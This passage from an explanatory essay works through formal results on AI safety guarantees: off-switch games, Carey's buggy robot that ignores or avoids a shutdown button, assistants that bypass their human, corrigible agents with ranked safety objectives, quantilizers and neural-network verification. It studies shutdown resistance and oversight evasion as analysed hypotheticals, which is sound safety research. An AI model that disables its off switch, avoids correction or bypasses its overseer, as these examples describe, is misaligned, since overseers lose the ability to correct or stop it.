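A designer might therefore make the robot less sure of itself, but this can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise warns that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking, making it too inefficient to be useful.

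The other assumptions have thresholds too. If asking the human reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worth 9 − c − 10e, so the robot stops deferring even to a perfect human once c exceeds 1. If the robot can disable the switch, find out U in some other way without reducing its payoff, and then decide, it gets 9 without her, so it would prefer to disable the switch if she made any mistakes at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it alongside the need for a sufficiently rational human and a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty.

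### A robot with a sign error

So far the robot's beliefs about what the human wants have been uncertain but correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot with a bug in those beliefs. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In this framework, a robot learns what a human wants from her behaviour.

In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot then calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

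The human can now press a button to tell the robot to shut down after it has started the risky action. A faulty robot ignores the button. It is uncertain about θ, but it calculates that carrying on is better than shutting down for either value of θ, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its decision. If she tells it to stop, it concludes that she has made a mistake. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these games contribute −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

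Carey keeps the fault rate at 10%, but with his numbers and a human who always gives the best orders, the average score is negative at any fault rate above about 5.9%. A working robot scores 2 or 1, which averages 1.5, and a faulty robot scores 2 or −50, which averages −24. If a fraction q of robots are faulty, the overall average is therefore 1.5 − 25.5q.

Hard-coding the robot to shut down when told to lets the human order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can press the button if there is one, and the average is then negative again.

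Carey tries two ways to remove the robot's reason for avoiding the button. One is to give it a large reward for shutting down, but then robots that work properly shut down too, and nobody gains anything. The other is to make the reward exactly equal to what the robot would expect to get by carrying on from the point where the human can press the button. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

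Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, verified module that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove it. The payment filter that caps spending at $1,000 a day is a module like this. But the proof that the cap holds assumes that the program can't get around the filter, whereas Carey wants a robot that would have no incentive to try.

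### A human who sees less

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the robot's goal correct and the human rational, but lets each of them see only part of the situation. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files on the human's computer. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

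| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. The human can't tell which type of code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Overall, always waiting earns 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan bypasses the human half the time, even though both players want the same thing and neither has made a mistake.

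Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without losing anything if its observations add nothing to what the human has seen, and that it never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant has seen. Between these extremes, we might therefore expect the assistant to defer more as the human learns more.

That is true in the file example. Suppose the human can see the type of code with probability v. When she can, she makes the right choice in all four cases, and waiting earns 2 on average. When she can't, waiting earns 1 on average. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 + v, which is more than 1.75 when v is above 75%. Letting the assistant tell her the type of code would solve the problem completely.

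But the opposite can also happen. In a second example, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are again two types of code.

| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask, which earns 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She then knows that a request means type B, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and avoid the loss of 5. This plan earns 4/3, while always asking would earn 7/6. Giving the human more information therefore makes the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which the assistant always waits, but hardly ever waits once it can send one more kind of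 message.

Testing an assumption only at its two extremes doesn't show what happens in between. A threshold found in one example may not exist in another, or may work in the opposite direction.

Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to worry about an assistant even if it bypasses the human only when this gives her a higher payoff, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she wants. For instance, she might want the assistant to ask before it deletes her files.

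### Ranking safety above the task

In all these games, the robot defers only when it calculates that deferring is worthwhile. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead makes deference valuable in itself. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, a deliberately short list because Nayebi's bounds on agreement grow with the number of objectives. From most to least important, they are:

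1. *Deference:* +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. *Access to the switch:* a penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the switch works.
3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact:* a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. *The task:* how useful the result is, from −B to B.

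The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights, α₁ to α₅, must have large enough gaps between them. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. The right-hand side is 60 + 25 + 10 = 95, so the condition holds. An agent that waits scores at least 100 − 60 − 50 − 10 = −20, while one that acts without permission scores at most −100 + 60 + 10 = −30. So the agent always waits, however often the human makes mistakes and whatever she can see. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and keeps its impact low.

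The human is worse off for this when her judgement is poor. In the payment example with an error rate of 30%, waiting is worth 6 to her and acting is worth 8, but the repaired robot waits anyway. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still be harmful, for instance if the human approves everything it proposes. To prove that she benefits, he has to assume that she stops the agent whenever shutdown looks better given what she knows, and that shutdown isn't itself harmful on average. So he still needs a rational human to prove that deferring benefits her, though not to prove that the agent defers. She also has to answer every request. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the related problem of when to use human oversight if it is limited.

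A real system would have to learn the five scores, and Nayebi allows for errors:

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error).

Failure means that the agent acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. The planning error is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. C depends on the margins by which safe behaviour outscores unsafe behaviour. With the weights above, and a smallest possible impact penalty of 0.5, the margins are 10, 50 and 5, so C is 1/10 + 1/50 + 1/5 = 0.32. To keep the chance of failure below 1% with perfect planning, the scoring error must be below about 0.008. An error of 0.0001 in the deference score is too large, because the weight of 100 multiplies it to 0.01.

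The scoring error here is the largest error over all possible histories. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean squared error, which engineers can estimate by testing a sample of cases, but the proof requires the worst-case error, which a sample can miss.

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the agent acts repeatedly. Nayebi assumes that any new agents it creates inherit the same five objectives, and that it multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each round of delay. Future rewards might now tempt it to break a rule today, so each margin has to exceed

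2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

Nayebi notes that when γ is 1/2 or more, a larger weight on deference can't achieve this, and the designer has to clip the rewards (cap their size). The low-impact margin requires an even smaller γ. Because that margin is always less than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than four times α₄, γ must be below 1/9 without clipping, which means the agent gives little weight to anything beyond the next round. The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.05, ten rounds multiply it by more than 500 billion. Clipping might help, but only if it limits future rewards without shrinking the current margins. The one-round theorem is a real repair, but the many-round version is far from supporting a claim about a payment program that runs all day.

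In a comment on Nayebi's summary of the work, a reader objected that an agent with strictly ranked goals might think only about the top one, since even a tiny chance of improving it would outweigh everything below. Nayebi replied that the top four goals are checks on the current step, and that waiting satisfies the first. The commenter accepted this but said the challenge is getting an actual AI that applies its safety goals only to the current step.

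This is a serious objection, because the theorem describes an agent that already comes close to maximising the weighted sum. Developers can train a network with the sum as its reward, but the network may learn to pursue something else. In Nayebi's formula this would appear as planning error, and the proof gives no reason to expect that error to be small.

### Testing other guarantees

An engineer can use the same procedure on other guarantees:

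1. List the assumptions, including those hidden in the definitions, such as which moves each player has and what each can see.
2. Relax one assumption at a time, keep the others fixed and redo the calculation.
3. Find the value at which the conclusion fails.
4. Ask whether anyone can measure the real value well enough to know which side of the threshold it is on.

The last step separates the relaxations most clearly.

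| Assumption | Where the result fails in the examples | Can anyone measure the real value? |
|---|---|---|
| The human never errs | Error rate above 10% | Yes, with staged requests whose right answers are known |
| Asking is free | Cost above 1 | Roughly, from the time it takes |
| The human sees what the assistant sees | She sees the type of code less than 75% of the time | Only for facts that someone has thought to list |
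| The robot's reward function is correct | More than 5.9% of robots are faulty | Not directly, because nobody can count undiscovered bugs |
| The learned scores are accurate | Error above about 0.008 in any situation, for a 1% chance of failure | Not by sampling, which can miss the worst situation |

Even when the value can be measured, the engineer has to measure the right one. The company can test how often its staff wrongly block good payments, but it also needs to know what error rate the robot assumes.

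Relaxing one assumption at a time can miss failures that appear only when several are relaxed together. In the payment example, an error rate of 6% is acceptable on its own, and so is a cost of 0.5 for asking. Together they reduce the value of waiting to 9 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 7.9, and the robot stops deferring. Once the engineer has found the individual thresholds, she should also test the assumptions together at values she thinks are realistic.

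She can also test the conclusion directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, turns records of AI agents' past actions into tests of how they respond to shutdown. If a system resists, she knows at least one assumption is false for that system, but she still has to find out which.

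## Proving a claim for a whole class of agents or worlds

The off-switch proofs fully specify the human, the robot and the payoffs, and several of them fail when one of those details is wrong. An engineer can sometimes avoid this by leaving the detail out of the proof. For example, the payment-filter proof makes no assumptions about how a program decides what to pay. However, a filter can only enforce rules that are simple to check.

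Researchers have found ways to prove more ambitious claims while leaving a lot undescribed. Credal sets leave part of the world unspecified, quantilizers allow for harms nobody has thought of, and a theorem about world models covers agents whose internal workings nobody understands. In each case, the engineer still has to get something else exactly right.

### Planning for the worst world that fits

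An engineer who doesn't know the right probability distribution can put every one she can't rule out into a credal set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses this rule for choosing an action from a credal set C:

choose the a that maximises min over ν in C of E_ν[reward of a].

The agent works out each action's average result under every distribution in the set, then picks the action whose worst average is best.

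Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, called *arms* after the levers on slot machines. Arm A gives an average reward somewhere between 0.45 and 0.9, and arm B gives exactly 0.5. The worst case is 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B, so a cautious agent picks B and is guaranteed 0.5 on average. If A's average is really 0.9, the agent gets 0.4 less per round than it would have from A. An engineer who thought that every average between 0.45 and 0.9 was equally likely would value A at 0.675 and pick it, but she could only guarantee 0.45.

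The figure of 0.9 doesn't affect the choice, so the engineer can be completely wrong about it without weakening the guarantee. But she does need to be right about B. If B might yield anything from 0.4 to 0.6, its worst case is below A's, and the agent switches to A, which guarantees 0.45.

People often choose in a similar way. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people will pay more for a bet on the first urn than for the same bet on the second, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because if each bet pays $100, an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about average winnings must value the bets on red and black from the same urn at $100 in total. But someone who thinks the second urn is between 40% and 60% red, and judges each bet by its worst case, values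 each bet on that urn at $40 and each bet on the first at $50.

She can also do better by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. The bet is then worth $50 on average, whatever the mixture is. Randomising never helps an expected-utility maximiser in this way, but it can help an agent that plans for the worst case, as in the earlier example of the choice that can't be undone.

### Learning with a partial description

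So far the agent has known its credal set, but Kosoy's thesis is mainly about agents that have to learn it. Such an agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which attaches a credal set to every action. A hypothesis is true if each outcome comes from some distribution in the set for the action taken. That distribution can be any member of the set, and it can depend on what the agent did earlier.

This approach still assumes realizability, but the assumption is much weaker than AIXI's because the list only has to contain a true *partial* description of the environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that agents in the physical world need partial descriptions because, like Emmy, they are too small to hold an exact one. They and others have developed the wider theory, called *infra-Bayesianism*.

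Kosoy gives the example of a town with one road from the houses to the beach, another from the houses to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. A program sets the traffic lights each day. The residents make a steady number of trips on average, but they switch between the beach and the cinema unpredictably, possibly in response to the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average total number of trips from the houses and the average number on the third road, but not how the trips from the houses are split between the beach and the cinema.

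If there are no queues and the lights repeat every 60 seconds, a driver whose light is red for r seconds of each cycle waits r²/120 seconds on average. Suppose the light is red for 20 seconds on the beach road and 40 seconds on the cinema road. The average waits are then 3.3 and 13.3 seconds, and in the worst case everyone goes to the cinema. With 30 seconds of red on each road, the average wait is 7.5 seconds however the residents split between the two. For drivers on the third road, the total wait at the two crossings also falls, from 16.7 seconds to 15. The program can prove that the equal setting has the better worst case without any theory of why residents choose their destinations.

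The proofs limit regret, but Kosoy defines regret in a more lenient way than usual. Over N rounds it is

N × (the best worst-case reward of any action) − (the agent's expected total reward),

where the worst cases are those the true hypothesis allows, and the world makes the agent's total as low as that hypothesis permits. If A pays 0.9 every time, an agent that always picks B has an ordinary regret of 0.4 per round, but its regret in Kosoy's sense is zero.

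This is less of a concession when the list also contains more precise hypotheses. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all of them must earn about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If "A yields exactly 0.9" is on the list and true, the agent must end up earning close to 0.9.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It finds the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results narrow down the set. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the world will do within it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and a term that hardly grows with N, the expected regret is at most on the order of

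(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N.

D_Z is the dimension of the space containing the hypotheses, D_W is the number of conditions each hypothesis places on the average outcome, and R measures the size of the hypotheses. S measures the angle at which those conditions cut through the set of possible outcomes, and the bound becomes useless as S approaches zero. The bound on total regret grows with √N, so the agent needs four times as many rounds to halve the bound on its regret per round. Doubling D_Z quadruples the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so it holds even if the traffic program can choose from infinitely many timings. If there is a clear enough gap between the hypotheses, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

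The theorem requires each condition to be an equation about averages, like the fixed total of trips. "A gives a reward between 0.45 and 0.9" is a pair of inequalities, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has to learn those limits from its rewards alone. Kosoy warns that simple problems of this type often have poor regret bounds.

Appel and Kosoy extend the approach to a much wider range of problems, including tasks that consist of repeated episodes. For T episodes of H steps each, with s states and k actions, their regret bound is on the order of H√(s³kT), while the best earlier one was on the order of H²(skT²)^(1/3). With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, the new bound is lower after about 6,400 episodes, if we ignore constants and logarithms. They accept the lenient definition of regret because earlier work had shown that, in some problems of this kind, regret measured against the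 best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

The paper's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether a fast one could achieve a similar bound. Its result therefore weakens the assumption about the world but still requires an agent with a great deal of computing power.

Infra-Bayesianism uses the word "crisp" in a sense unrelated to whether a model is crisp or wide. In that theory, a *crisp* belief is one that a credal set of ordinary probability distributions can represent. The theory also has more general beliefs, which attach extra weights and constants to the distributions.

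How much usefulness a program loses by planning for the worst case depends on how much the credal set allows. Suppose the engineer describes the bank exactly but puts no limits on who sends the invoices. In the worst case every invoice is fraudulent, so the safest policy is to pay nobody. To get a useful program, she has to rule out some possibilities, and the guarantee then depends on her being right to rule them out.

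### Choosing from what people already do

Sometimes the engineer knows how the world works but can't list everything that matters to her. If the score leaves something out, a maximiser may pick an action that is terrible in that respect. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed *quantilizers* as an alternative to maximisers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), quotes her example of a maximiser that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

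A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* of actions that people trust. For the payment program, this could be the distribution of what experienced clerks do with an invoice. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains, with the same relative probabilities as before.

If q is 0.1, each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely, and every other action gets a probability of zero. (An action on the borderline may be partly kept.) So if P(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

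Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the base distribution).

If the clerks cause an average of 0.001 units of damage per invoice, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes an average of at most 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, or that this type of damage exists.

Suppose the clerks choose equally among 1,000 actions. One action causes 1 unit of damage, the others cause none, and the faulty score ranks the damaging one highest. The clerks choose the damaging action one time in 1,000, while a maximiser chooses it every time. The quantilizer keeps the 100 highest-ranked actions and chooses equally among them, so it chooses the damaging action one time in 100.

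The condition that the cost is never negative matters because the quantilizer may discard actions with negative costs, which offset the positive costs in the clerks' average. If half of the clerks' actions cost 1 and the other half cost −1, the clerks' average cost is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the first half, and its average cost would then be 1, which is more than twice the clerks' average.

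No rule that satisfies the bound for every possible cost can achieve higher expected utility than the quantilizer with the same q. If an agent gave an action a probability above P(a)/q, a cost on that action alone would break the bound. Any agent that satisfies the bound must therefore keep each action's probability at or below P(a)/q, and it maximises expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions the most probability this cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

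A similar agent, which is easy to build, draws ten actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times its original probability, so the expected cost is again at most ten times the clerks'. The same argument applies to a language model that writes ten replies and keeps the best one, as long as people trust the model's ordinary replies.

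However, a quantilizer can't do much that people wouldn't have done anyway. If the clerks' actions have utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, they average 0.5, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95, close to a maximiser's 1. But if clerks would think of a brilliant plan only once in a billion invoices, the quantilizer will use it at most once in a hundred million invoices.

One critic concludes that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, an optimiser choosing from a very short list of strategies, about ten when q = 0.1. This fairly describes what the agent can achieve, but it ignores the protection against unknown costs. An optimiser with a fixed list of ten strategies will always use a disastrous one if it is on the list and scores highest. A quantilizer in effect draws ten new strategies from the base distribution each time, so a strategy that clerks rarely use will rarely be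 among them.

### Rare disasters and long sequences

The bound is a multiple of the clerks' expected cost, which nobody knows for rare disasters. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 invoices, with no disaster in any of them. If the true chance of disaster were 0.3% per invoice, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000. So the company can't confidently put the clerks' chance below 0.3%, and the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is ten times that, or 3%.

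Even a known, tiny chance of ruin per invoice can be a problem for a company that handles many invoices. If a clerk has a one in 100 million chance of ruining the company with each invoice, the risk over a million invoices a year is about 1%. With the quantilizer, it could be nearly 10%.

The proof also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. But a thousand copies of a program that all sell a share at the same time may start a crash, even though one trader selling a share does no harm. The base distribution doesn't reflect this risk, because the clerks never acted together.

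Repeated use can weaken the bound further. If each invoice is a separate case and the damage adds up, the quantilizer does at most 1 unit of damage over 100 invoices, compared with 0.1 for the clerks, so the ratio is still ten. The ratio can be much larger when a harm requires a particular sequence of actions. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps and a clerk has a 10% chance of taking each one. A clerk completes the fraud once in 10 billion attempts. If the fraudulent step scores highest each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only that step and completes the fraud every time. Over n decisions, the factor in the bound can grow from 1/q to (1/q)ⁿ.

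The engineer can restore the original factor by ranking whole ten-step plans and choosing once, but this makes the agent much less useful. To keep the overall factor at ten while choosing separately at each step, she would have to set q at about 0.79, so the agent could discard only the worst fifth of the clerks' actions each time. Quantilizers therefore suit single decisions, or sets of decisions that don't affect one another, better than long projects.

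### What a capable agent must know

Credal sets and quantilizers are designs, so they don't help an engineer who is given a finished agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any agent is good enough at a wide range of tasks, whatever its design, its policy must contain an approximate *world model*, a description of how its actions affect the world.

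In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy, which means that the same goal and history always lead to the same action. Goals consist of steps such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in that state next", and they can offer alternatives. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n,

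its chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance.

This is a limit on regret, measured in lost chances of success. The theorem requires nothing else of the agent, not even consistent preferences, beliefs or a utility function.

An engineer extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose that when the payment program sends an invoice to the bank, the bank approves it at once with probability 0.2 and otherwise holds it for review. The engineer, who doesn't know this probability, picks a number k and gives the program the goal of *either* pressing the blue button and then getting at most k instant approvals in 50 submissions, *or* pressing the green button and then getting more than k.

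A competent program presses green if k is 3, because more than three approvals is much more likely, and blue if k is 30. The engineer raises k from zero until the program switches. With k at 9, blue has a 44% chance of success and green 56%. With k at 10, blue has 58% and green 42%. A perfect agent switches at 10, which gives an estimate of 10 out of 50, or 0.2. The engineer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole model.

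An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with fifty submissions has depth 101, because each submission takes two steps and pressing the button takes one. With P = 0.2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.32/90), or about 0.06, so the estimate is between 0.14 and 0.26. The bound is cautious, since an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at exactly 10.

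The observer in Savage's example misjudged Jones because the value of the convertible depended on the weather. This mistake can't arise here, because the agent is choosing between two ways to reach the same goal and success counts the same either way. Theorems in Savage's tradition also recover only what an agent seems to believe, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities. If the agent is competent according to its own world model, rather than in the real world, their procedure recovers that model instead.

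To check that an agent's failure rate is below δ, an engineer has to know the best possible chance of success, and usually needs a model of the environment to calculate it. Without one, she can't tell whether what she has extracted from the agent is the truth about the environment or the agent's mistaken beliefs. Either could be useful, but she needs the truth to prove what happens when the agent acts.

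Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be perfect even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. For instance, if all its actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, whatever those effects are. An agent with long-term goals has to learn these probabilities because it must compare different routes.

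They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error with goals of depth 100 fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though all of these agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. But the agents chose their actions by planning with a learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model an agent already has, and doesn't test whether agents built without one acquire it.

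### An idealised world

Most of the theorem's assumptions are about the environment rather than the agent. The agent must be able to see the current state, the probabilities must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The last condition rules out choices that can't be undone. The payment program's real environment doesn't meet it, because money sent to a swindler usually can't be recovered.

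These tests can also miss rare events. If the bank loses an invoice one time in 1,000, the chance of no losses in 50 submissions is about 95%. A competent program will bet on "no losses" straight away, so the estimated loss rate is zero. The program could believe that the bank never loses anything and still pass every test of this length. To show that an agent knows about rare disasters, an engineer would need to set it much longer goals, and the agent would have to be good at achieving them.

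A model of this kind also doesn't show what would happen if the world worked differently. If the bank replaces its software, the extracted model of the old bank may be useless. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle every goal perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Richens and Everitt had shown earlier that agents that adapt to enough changes in their environment must know more about causes.

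Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes some of these conditions. His agents can choose at random, as language models usually do, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the blue and green buttons, and then plays as well as possible, always has at least half of the best chance of success. So it would meet the requirement at δ = 1/2 while revealing nothing. For an agent that makes m attempts at the same step, with goals of depth 2m + 1, the error is at most

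√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The engineer can ask the program to get either one instant approval in one submission or a run of submissions with no instant approvals. If P is 0.2, a run of seven submissions has a 21% chance of containing no instant approvals, so a perfect agent prefers the run. For a run of eight, the chance is 17%, so it prefers the single approval. From these two choices, the engineer can infer that P is between about 0.188 and 0.204. By combining longer runs of each kind, the engineer can make the error shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m, which is faster than the 1/√m of the original theorem.

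Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't fully see their environment. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. After the first button, such an agent can press buttons at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make its 50 submissions. It may reach the goal without knowing that it has. It only has to get the first choice right, and for that it needs the probability. He notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. A real agent that has a deadline and is judged on what it can see may therefore not need to know as much.

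### Where the idealisation goes

| Method | What can stay undescribed | What has to be right | What the engineer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal sets | How the world behaves within stated limits | The limits; for the best learning bounds, enough computing power | Rewards above the worst case |
| Quantilizers | The costs that people care about | The base distribution, and that an action costs the same whoever takes it | Plans that people would hardly ever think of; protection over long sequences |
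| World-model theorem | The agent's design, training and motives | The agent's competence, in a finite and unchanging world without traps | Any claim about what the agent will do |

The engineer should use the method whose assumptions she can check best. A company with years of records from careful clerks has good evidence about a base distribution, at least for ordinary mistakes. The operator of a traffic system may know the total number of trips accurately but have no idea where people will go next weekend, so a credal set suits that case.

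The world-model theorem is less directly useful for a guarantee, because two agents with the same knowledge can behave very differently. A program that knows which invoices the bank will approve could use that knowledge to pay the company's debts promptly or to get a fraud past the bank's checks. The theorem would be more useful as part of a larger proof, in which an engineer uses the extracted model to predict the results of a plan before the agent carries it out. The engineer would need an agent that responds properly to thousands of strange either-or goals, and a world with no traps.

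## Proving a claim about the trained network itself

An engineer who can only give an agent goals and watch its choices needs a theorem like the one about world models, but if she also has the file containing the trained network, she can reason about the network directly. A neural network is a long formula made of *units* arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant. In the most common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero, a step called *ReLU*. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*, and they determine its output for every input. A proof about the formula therefore applies to the real network without assuming an ideal reasoner. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the network always finishes its calculation. The difficulties are the amount of calculation the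 proof takes and the need to specify in numbers what the network ought to do.

### Checking every input

The simplest way to prove a claim about a network is to run it on every possible input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between *verifiers*, programs that try to prove claims about networks automatically. One of its standard test sets, ACAS Xu, contains 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and only five inputs. If every input is a 32-bit number, there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 10³¹ years. Testing a grid of inputs takes less computation but proves nothing about the inputs between the grid points.

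Cleverer methods exist, but probably none is fast for every network. In a problem called *3-SAT*, you get a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and have to say whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. A small network can represent any such list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one unit like this for each condition, plus two for each variable to detect values between 0 and 1. Some input makes the network output "no failures" exactly when the list has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The contest includes 100 networks of this type. Their designer knows the right answers, so they can also be used to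 catch verifiers that give wrong ones.

### Pushing ranges through a layer

Most verifiers use *bound propagation*, which works out what a whole range of inputs can lead to, one layer at a time. Take two inputs, a and b, each somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a layer with two units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a − b).

The network outputs y = h₁ − h₂, and the engineer wants to prove that y never falls below 0.75.

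The sum a + b is between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ is too. The difference a − b is between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.2. These intervals only show that y is between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2, so the proof fails even though the claim is true. In fact y can't be 0.6, because a would have to be 0.4 for h₁ to be 0.8 and 0.6 for h₂ to be 0.2. The intervals allow this combination because they are calculated separately for each unit, ignoring that both units read the same a.

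The error grows with depth. Suppose every layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with constants added to keep all values positive. After two layers, the first output is 2a plus a constant. Its true range is twice as wide as the range of a, but the calculated interval is four times as wide. After 20 layers, the intervals are about 1,000 times too wide. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason but work well in practice.

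One remedy is to carry straight-line bounds from layer to layer instead of plain numbers. As long as a − b is between −0.2 and 0.2, h₂ is never more than 0.5(a − b) + 0.1. This gives

y ≥ (a + b) − 0.5(a − b) − 0.1 = 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.1 ≥ 0.7,

which is closer but still not enough. The verifier can also split the problem into cases. If a is at least b, then h₂ = a − b and y = 2b, which is at least 0.8. If a is less than b, then h₂ = 0 and y = a + b, which is also at least 0.8. That proves the claim. But each unit that might go either way can double the number of cases, and 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰. The best verifiers therefore split only a few units at a time and use straight-line bounds for the others.

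### What verifiers can handle

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in 2026, compared with eight teams in the 2025 contest described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 organisers set 3,618 problems about 553 networks. These are some of them:

| What the network does | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
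|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the same label |
| Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | The advice follows stated rules over ranges of positions and speeds |
| Classifies photos (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
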